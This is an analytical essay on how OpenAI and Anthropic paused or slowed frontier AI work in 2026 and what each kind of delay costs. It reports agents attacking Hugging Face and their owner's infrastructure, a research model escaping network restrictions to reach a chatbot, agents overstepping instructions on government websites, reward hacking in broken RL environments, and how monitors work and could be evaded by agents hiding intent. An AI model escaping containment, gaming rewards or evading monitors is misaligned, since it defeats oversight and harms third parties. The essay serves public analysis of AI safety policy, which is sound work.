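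OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week halt. On 20 July, it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that training depended on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for RL then fell sharply. If the two weeks began on 20 July, they ended on about 3 August, before OpenAI had its first evidence about Astra and two weeks before it disclosed the halt. In that case, the break-in alone would explain the halt, although OpenAI's August announcement gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

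Astra kept running during that period, but OpenAI had stopped the training that would have improved its next products. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for RL experiments with Astra-class models went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures.

OpenAI held back its largest run for longer. That run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the delay affected later releases more than Astra's own. OpenAI used the time for smaller runs, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It isn't clear whether the largest run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

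OpenAI lifted the restrictions on Astra gradually, moving its workloads one at a time into environments with stronger isolation from the internet and its other systems. It started with safety and alignment research. On 18 August, a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs but did not say how many.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which slows work without stopping it. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring previously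 concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest. It now covers all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and every use of Astra with tools.

An agent that hides its intentions could still defeat part of this system. OpenAI had found a year earlier that monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't eliminate misbehaviour and can lead the model to conceal its intent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce that danger.

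### The wider pause in September

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

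This pause was much broader than the August halt, because it stopped evaluations and everyday use by staff as well as training. But the phrase "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities. If so, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, which doesn't involve tools. OpenAI's later statement supports that reading, since it mentions resuming only RL and internal inference. The same wording suggests that customers never lost access. The pause also didn't cover less capable models.

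The pause became public on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that within days OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of the model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

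OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause afterwards. If the wider pause began only when OpenAI announced it, most of the work stopped for six days.

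OpenAI had decided to restart only after verifying that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. For the red-teaming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses and mistakes in services that it runs, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. OpenAI reported the flaw to Brotli's maintainers, who released a corrected version, so the pause also benefited people outside the company.

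The tests found serious problems, so they were more than a formality, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they may sound. OpenAI reported that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. Difficult routes may still exist, as may easy ones that a monitor would notice. The second condition also required only that OpenAI do more testing, whatever the result, and OpenAI chose the tests and judged the outcome itself.

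Outsiders had reviewed some of OpenAI's defences, but not as a condition of the restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

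### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars. OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to computing power for 2026, so even 15 million dollars would cover less than three hours of that spending. The engineers' time and the delay to research must have cost far more.

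The delay to Astra is hard to measure because OpenAI never published an original release date. On 1 September, 25 days after announcing the slowdown, the company said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and promised to make the model available soon. The July restrictions began 43 days before that decision, so they could have delayed it by at most 43 days. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web.

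The best evidence of how much the stricter rules for Astra held back research comes from OpenAI's records of how it used its chips. In the week after the rules took effect on 7 August, the chips allocated to RL work with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of these chips fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

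So the August restrictions mostly changed which models OpenAI worked on. Researchers also reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra. Although the company described itself as slowing down that month, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, and a count of experiments doesn't measure their size or importance.

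OpenAI still lost some research progress by moving the chips to work on weaker models. Researchers had presumably been using Astra because they expected to learn more from it. But a method that works on an older model may also work on Astra's successor, so a week of substitute research is much more useful than a week of idle chips. The July shutdown probably set research back more per day, because RL computing power fell sharply and most of the remaining Astra work was testing safeguards.

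Monitoring could reduce OpenAI's lead more than its other precautions, because it doesn't end when training resumes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its computing power it monitors, and the effect on its lead depends heavily on that share. Suppose its computing power doubles every year. If the 20 percent applied to everything, OpenAI would have as much left for other work as it had in total about three months earlier. If it applied to a quarter of its computing power, the setback would be less than four weeks. As with the 2023 pledge, the actual loss of lead would probably be smaller.

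### What the time bought

Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added decoys, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

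But OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining. Much of the improvement must therefore predate the pause, and comparing two different models can't show how much the extra weeks added. The decoy test is a clearer gain, since OpenAI designed it using what it had learned in July.

Containment improved less than OpenAI had hoped. OpenAI spent August adding controls to keep agents off the internet, but one reached the internet in September. OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. During the September pause, the company's own agents found further weaknesses that the August work had missed. OpenAI might well have found some of them with a longer pause in August, but only if it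 had thought to use agents this way.

### What Anthropic and Meta did

OpenAI's main rivals did not join the pause. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. The two companies differed less in practice, since Anthropic also halted some training for several weeks that summer after incidents of its own.

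The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up. Meta had some of the same reasons to slow down as OpenAI, since its models had also tried to get out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Meta could benefit from OpenAI's pause even without speeding up. If it was three months behind and kept its usual pace, a complete two-week stop at OpenAI would have reduced the gap to two and a half months. OpenAI's stop was far from complete, so Meta probably gained less.

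The US government did not intend to make the others stop. Donald Trump said in late September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress because it was well ahead of China. Pachocki had said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries.

### Toner's argument for a safety bar

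Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

A bar has an advantage over a fixed delay. A 14-day rule wastes ten days of a developer's lead if it can secure its systems in four days, and lets it restart 26 days too early if it needs 40. OpenAI followed Toner's principle most closely with the large RL run, which it restarted after putting the new security requirements in place. The September pause also had conditions instead of an end date, although they were vague.

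The difficulty is that someone has to set the standard and decide when the developer has met it. OpenAI did both, and in August it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. A company that writes its own rules while a valuable model is on hold has a reason to write rules that the model can pass, though old rules may well need rewriting when the dangers they describe become real. A fixed 14-day delay is cruder but harder to manipulate, because its length doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

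Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He expected the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify internally. If verification stays hard, an honest developer might have to wait a very long time to meet a high bar, and commercial pressure will be strongest in those cases.

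### Repair, cover or caution

A less flattering interpretation is that OpenAI was repairing damage and called it pacing. Its agents had attacked other companies and its own infrastructure, so it had to investigate and secure its systems before it could safely continue. Some of the repairs used protections it already had. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to the agents it was testing.

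Others doubted the announcement would lead to much. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called it "the case for safety by press release" and asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight, according to the technology site tbreak. thezvi was more welcoming but said the details and follow-through mattered. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

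Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI wanted an excuse for disappointing its investors, who may forgive slow growth more readily if it comes from prudence, which can be temporary, than from bad management, which tends to last. But the timing doesn't fit very well, because a pause in July can't explain weak sales in the spring, and halting the training of unreleased models has little immediate effect on revenue. Keeping staff is a more plausible business motive. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Freedman thought that more researchers would have left without a pause.

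OpenAI's motives matter less if one asks what it would have done had it cared only about its products and costs. It would surely still have shut down the compromised systems in July, because agents that attack their owner's infrastructure are bad for business. OpenAI would therefore have lost the first days of that pause under any management, and counting them as lead spent on caution would give the company credit for having the accident.

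The case that OpenAI acted out of caution gets stronger over these weeks. It restored a limited way for models to run code "fairly quickly", so it could probably have restarted its largest run well before 28 August, but it chose to wait for more evidence. The September incident did no known damage outside OpenAI, yet the company stopped work with all its most capable models, when one that cared only about its products might have closed the gap and stopped one run.

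Astra's slowdown is the clearest example of caution, because no accident forced it. OpenAI tested the model, found that it might be dangerous and restricted its use. The framework required this, but OpenAI had written it and could have weakened it first, as Anthropic did in February with its own pledge to pause. Yet researchers found substitute work more easily during this step than during the others, so it may have used up very little of OpenAI's lead.

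Stopping voluntarily may even have saved OpenAI time, because a developer that stops on its own can decide when to start again. In June the government had ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, and Anthropic couldn't end that order by itself. There is no sign that officials were preparing a similar order against OpenAI, but another attack like the one in July would have made one more likely.

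## Pretraining delayed and new models kept out of research: Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic slowed some of its own training before it asked the rest of the industry to slow down. At the end of August 2026, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer. An RL environment is a simulated setting where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Some of Anthropic's environments were broken, and the company hadn't filtered all of them out. A broken environment might give a high score to a model that got round a restriction, teaching it to do so again. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei later gave the incomplete filtering as one cause of incidents at Anthropic that resembled OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face but were less serious.

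On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

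He proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require an exemption from American antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones, perhaps over a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

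Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae objected that letting others check your work isn't the same as slowing down, and that every step that would slow anyone depended on somebody else. In the following weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and, only to vetted organisations, Mythos 5.2. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei partly answered Infobae's objection by describing steps that slow Anthropic whether or not anyone else follows.

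### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei saying the company did so "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

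Every later stage depends on pretraining, so unless Anthropic shortens RL or testing, the finished model will also be at least six weeks late, both for customers and for the company's own researchers. The wait for Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic's staff were using that model the whole time.

Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that it will make up for part, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Researchers can test ideas on small models and use the successful ones when the large run begins. They may also be able to use chips that the large run would have occupied. If this work recovered a third of the time, Anthropic would lose four weeks instead of six. The continuing research is probably large, since Epoch AI estimated that final training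 runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on computing power in 2024.

Over the past few months, Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The second group includes leaders of capabilities work, Diario TI reports. The transfer is big compared with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when the company disbanded it. It may also slow Anthropic for longer than the pretraining delay, because the capabilities teams will still be without these people in February.

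Several of the other changes concern theft and misbehaviour:

- Staff must now train and run especially sensitive models on computing clusters to which few people have access.
- The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is replacing outside software with its own where it can.
- Researchers are reviewing the RL environments and the pretraining data to improve alignment, which is where the summer's trouble partly began.
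- Before a more powerful training run, the company assesses the risks, and its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the assessment.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which flag attempts to use a model for harm, improve. Like the hold on Mythos Preview, this one ends when the safeguards are good enough. It doesn't affect models already on sale. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. That delay addresses the risk of a model misbehaving inside the company, which delaying a public release does not.

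Amodei presents these measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop any of them without breaking a promise.

### How the 14-day waiting period works

The 14-day waiting period starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. As soon as the company establishes that staff can safely use the model internally, those working on alignment, security and other safety research may do so. Researchers trying to make future models more capable have to keep using older models until the waiting period ends.

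Amodei aims the rule at recursive self-improvement. He distinguishes AI that assists human researchers, which Anthropic already uses heavily, from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He calls the second "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and thinks today's models can't do it but models in the near future might. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

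The comparison is a little loose, because a control rod reduces the number of new reactions that each reaction sets off, while a waiting period adds time between generations of models without changing the gain from each one.

This slows a developer more when the new model is more useful. Suppose capabilities research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the waiting period is *w* days. In those *w* days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The wait therefore sets them back by *w* − *w*/*s* days.

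| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Setback from 14 days | Setback from 60 days | Setback from 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait delays research only a little while new models help only a little, and the delay rises towards the full waiting period as they take over more of the work. This is a sensible property for a speed limit, since it slows research least when the danger is smallest. At present the 14-day wait probably delays Anthropic very little, since a new model would have to double the speed of research, compared with the model before it, for the company to lose even a week.

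A 14-day wait would also do little to restrain full recursive self-improvement. If a model could build a better successor in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a wait. With a 14-day wait, each generation would take three weeks, which still allows 17 in a year. A 90-day wait would allow fewer than four.

People also need to be able to do something useful during the delay. When Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it needed days of extra tests to examine a single danger. Two weeks may be enough to find out that something is wrong with a model, but are unlikely to be enough to retrain it and test the repair. Anthropic could keep a model with a known fault out of research for longer.

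The exemption may be worth more than the delay. For two weeks, safety researchers have a better tool than their colleagues in capabilities research, when normally both would get it at the same time. If automated alignment research works as well as Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest, a team could use those two weeks to finish several 48-hour searches for ways to correct a model's faults.

Anthropic currently decides what counts as safety work. Testing whether the new model deceives its users clearly counts, and using it to design a more efficient pretraining method clearly doesn't. A program that finds broken RL environments is harder to classify, since a model trained without those environments will probably be more honest and also better at its job.

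Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge where the line falls. But he doesn't say that anybody checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. The author, who runs coding agents every day, compares the rule to an agent's instruction file. One of his agents twice ignored an instruction written in capitals. The comparison is harsh on Anthropic's staff, who presumably know when they are breaking a company rule. It fits better for agents that already have the new model for safety work and could use it for something else.

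The rule also needs to define when training ends. OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4 for months after the model had "finished" training, and Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview. If capabilities researchers could use unfinished versions, they would get most of the new model's help before the 14 days began.

### The longer wait Amodei wants in law

Amodei proposes that the law require an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, notes that this is far longer than the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself.

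| | Anthropic's trial | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with a large increase in capability |
| Forbidden use | Research to make future models more capable | Advancing the next frontier models |
| Exempt | Alignment, security and other safety work | Safety work |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified government agency |

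The law would therefore require a longer wait, but perhaps for fewer models, because a small improvement might advance the frontier without counting as a large increase.

Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit. Competition is the most likely reason the first step is so short. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back by 45 days, slightly more than the pretraining delay, and the company would lose that time again with each new frontier model. A company whose lead is rarely more than a few months couldn't do this alone for long. Freedom Bunker says that a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any developer's lead, but this applies only to a developer that waits alone. If every American developer had to wait, the gaps between them would change much less.

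The second reason is that the law is meant for stronger models. Two weeks of delay may be enough while people still do most of the thinking, and Anthropic can use the trial to learn which kinds of work are hard to classify. An agency supervising models that could build their own successors would need much more time, and the power to extend the delay if a model proved hard to understand.

A 90-day wait could last longer than the gap between models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If training runs ended at similar intervals and both models were covered, the company would have a newer model before it was allowed to do capabilities research with the older one. Researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation out of date. That may be acceptable, or even intended, but it would change how AI companies work much more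 than the 14 days do.

The waiting period is one of five principles in the essay. Three others would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and the fifth covers pace more generally. Amodei would let regulators block a developer from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. He would not limit computing power. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no numbers, according to Diario TI. This is close to Helen Toner's idea of a safety bar, except that the developer wouldn't set the bar for itself.

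The proposal has better political prospects than it would have had in September. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump remains an obstacle. He dismissed the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An American law also wouldn't slow developers in China, so the wait would use up some of the American lead unless the two governments reached an agreement.

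### Rivals, customers and the share price

Google kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last being Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google claims that Neon ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Some of Amodei's critics contrasted this statement with his call to limit such self-improvement.

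The delay will hurt Anthropic in 2027, when it would otherwise have had its next model, so these releases don't measure the harm. Google had almost certainly pretrained the models before November, and Anthropic was still bringing out new products. Customers who changed supplier in November can't have done so over a model Anthropic had not begun to train, though the hold on general release could drive some customers away before 2027. In late November, anonymous people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI claimed that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, but the claim is hard to assess.

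On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, and the price had dipped below that a week before the essay. The rise alone does not show that investors rewarded caution or thought the delay would cost nothing.

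Neither conclusion is safe. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. A little under half of the day's gain came in early trading, when the price rose to $98.85. In its listing documents, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month". Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude had helped Anthropic build its own software faster, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, Mynavi News reports. Investors may have been reacting to evidence of what Claude can do.

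### Whether six weeks is a substantial concession

Amodei calls the extra time "very substantial" because leads between American companies are short. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. If it was level with OpenAI or Google, which seems at least as likely, it has accepted that it may be behind for a while. Anthropic also had more choice than OpenAI did in July, when OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed the start of a run that was under no immediate threat, as far as anyone has reported.

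Security is the one reason for the delay that a purely commercial company might also have acted on. Suppose Anthropic is six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers and a theft of the weights would wipe out that lead. Spending six weeks on better security would then preserve more of the lead, on average, than it used, provided that it lowered the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points for a six-month lead or 12 for a 12-month lead. Those are large reductions, but not absurd ones to expect when the company has just found 18,000 security problems. Anthropic would still lose six weeks to American rivals, who can overtake it without stealing its weights.

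In the October filing, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay. Amodei added alignment in the essay. He may have been giving a fuller account to a different audience, or the company may have found more to do with the time. The difference matters because, if theft was the main concern, a good part of the six weeks was ordinary protection of a very expensive asset. The transfer of capabilities staff to alignment is stronger evidence of caution, because a company that cared only about its next product would have less reason to do it.

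### The suspicion of a good story

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic described the same event as a business risk before the listing and as leadership in safety 11 days after it. One commenter accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the failure as "heroic moral restraint".

The filing makes the simplest version of that accusation less plausible. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the month the run was due to start, so it didn't invent the story after the date had passed. Tech Trenches also believes the schedule really changed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic may already have known in October that it wouldn't be ready on time.

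The step also looks smaller beside the company's other plans. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had listed deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house chip team among the signs that Anthropic was racing. He also listed Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic's leaders believe that and a rival is pulling ahead in January, they will be reluctant to extend the delay, even if the safety work is unfinished. Nobody else can insist on an extension, because Amodei's promise of one depends on whether the company itself is satisfied.

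Some critics think Anthropic wants the law for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers, which have large legal teams, would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out. He also thinks Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the first complaint, but a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for testing and evaluators, and wait a long time, just as it started to compete with Anthropic.

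Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics a better argument. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, a court could stop a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and the department would have to show that the model might very soon cause over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the provision on state rules, and in the November essay Amodei says states should be free to go further than federal law. He names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period, so it isn't yet clear which position Anthropic will press on legislators.

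OpenAI published a statement on the same day as the essay. Sam Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and the company asked other developers to promise never to build a superintelligence they couldn't control. It gave no threshold or timetable. Anthropic's measures are more specific, and at least some of them require a sacrifice.

### The case that it is far too little

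Anthropic's motives hardly matter to critics who expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous. According to thezvi, Amodei believes that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. On that view, carelessness is the main problem, so taking six weeks to secure the weights and clean up the training data is worthwhile. Thezvi agrees that careless developers can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate" for what comes next.

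Thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but thezvi sees no reason to assume that the company would notice in time. A six-week delay can't settle this disagreement. Anthropic may well fix many of the remaining problems by January if they are like the broken RL environments. But if nobody yet knows how to align a model much smarter than people, the company could be wrong to feel satisfied in January.

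Thezvi doubts that the proposed law would add enough. He likes the idea of mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with California law and another that it treats as the real one. He also says testing needs "teeth", so that a bad result has consequences.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than a waiting period. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A waiting period would still let developers build such AI later.

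Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Thezvi replies that the first argument counts only against a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, they disagree mostly about what governments can achieve, and Anthropic could use its influence to seek such an agreement. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and a longer delay in January would do little to resolve that.

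## What each form costs, and whether delaying release alone counts as caution

Releasing a model four months late usually hurts a company's sales more than starting a training run six weeks late. But the late training run almost certainly shrinks the developer's capability lead, while the late release may not shrink it at all if the developer keeps using the model for research. The forms of caution also reduce different risks, mainly those of the activity each one interrupts.

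| Form | What stops | What continues | Lead it uses up | Risks that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying release | Sale of a finished model | Internal use, including research on the successor | Release lead | Misuse by outsiders |
| Lengthening tests before release | Sale, until the tests end | Usually internal use | Release lead; also capability lead if staff have to wait | Misuse, and any flaw that the developer finds and repairs |
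| Postponing pretraining | The next large run | Smaller experiments; use and sale of existing models | Capability lead, then release lead | Theft or misbehaviour of the next model, if the developer uses the time to prevent them |
| Pausing RL | Further training of current models on tasks | Pretraining; use and sale of existing models | Capability lead, then release lead | Accidents during training |
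| Moving computing power to alignment | Some capabilities experiments | Everything else | Capability lead | Misalignment, if the research succeeds |
| Waiting period | Capabilities research with the new model | Safety work with it; capabilities research with older models | Capability lead | Self-improvement too fast for people to follow; hidden faults passing to the successor |
| Pausing internal deployment | All staff use of the new model | Work with older models | Capability lead | Accidents and sabotage inside the company |

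Pausing internal deployment is more restrictive than a waiting period, because safety researchers also lose access to the new model. A pause also tends to end when the developer has fixed something, whereas a waiting period ends on a set date.

### A leader four months ahead

Suppose a developer's best internal model is four months (about 122 days) ahead of its closest rival's. The rival releases every model as soon as it is ready, keeps to its usual pace and learns nothing from the leader's products. The leader takes one of the following steps once.

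| Step | Assumption | Capability lead lost | Capability lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a finished model for four months | Staff use it throughout | None | 4 months |
| Postpone pretraining by six weeks | Smaller research recovers half the time | 3 weeks | 3.3 months |
| Move 20 percent of research computing power to alignment for six months | Progress goes with the square root of computing power | 19 days | 3.4 months |
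| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | The new model would make that research 10 percent faster | 1.3 days | Just under 4 months |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | The same | 5.5 to 8.2 days | 3.7 to 3.8 months |

Withholding a finished model uses up only the release lead. If the leader finishes a model in January but releases it in May, when the rival finishes an equally good one, customers see no gap between the two, but the rival's best internal model is still four months behind the leader's.

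A developer that moves 20 percent of its research chips to other work progresses at 0.8^0.5, or about 0.894, of its former speed. Over six months, it loses 10.6 percent of its progress, or about 19 days.

The waiting periods follow the same formula as Anthropic's 14-day rule. If research goes 1.1 times as fast with the new model, a 14-day wait sets research back by 14 − 14/1.1, or about 1.3 days.

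A developer that postponed pretraining, moved the chips and waited 14 days once would lose about six weeks in total, if the steps don't affect one another. Nearly all of that loss would come from the late training run and the missing chips. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, and a developer with a lead of only one month would fall behind.

### How the results move with the assumptions

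| Step | What varies | Days of capability lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone pretraining by six weeks | Research recovers 90, 50 or 0 percent of the time | 4, 21 or 42 |
| Move 20 percent of computing power for six months | Progress goes with the fourth root of computing power, its square root, or computing power itself | 10, 19 or 37 |
| Wait 14 days | The new model makes research 5, 10 or 50 percent faster | 0.7, 1.3 or 4.7 |
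| Wait 60 days | The same | 2.9, 5.5 or 20 |
| Wait 90 days | The same | 4.3, 8.2 or 30 |

Smaller research recovers little of a pretraining delay if researchers can learn whether their ideas work only by training a large model.

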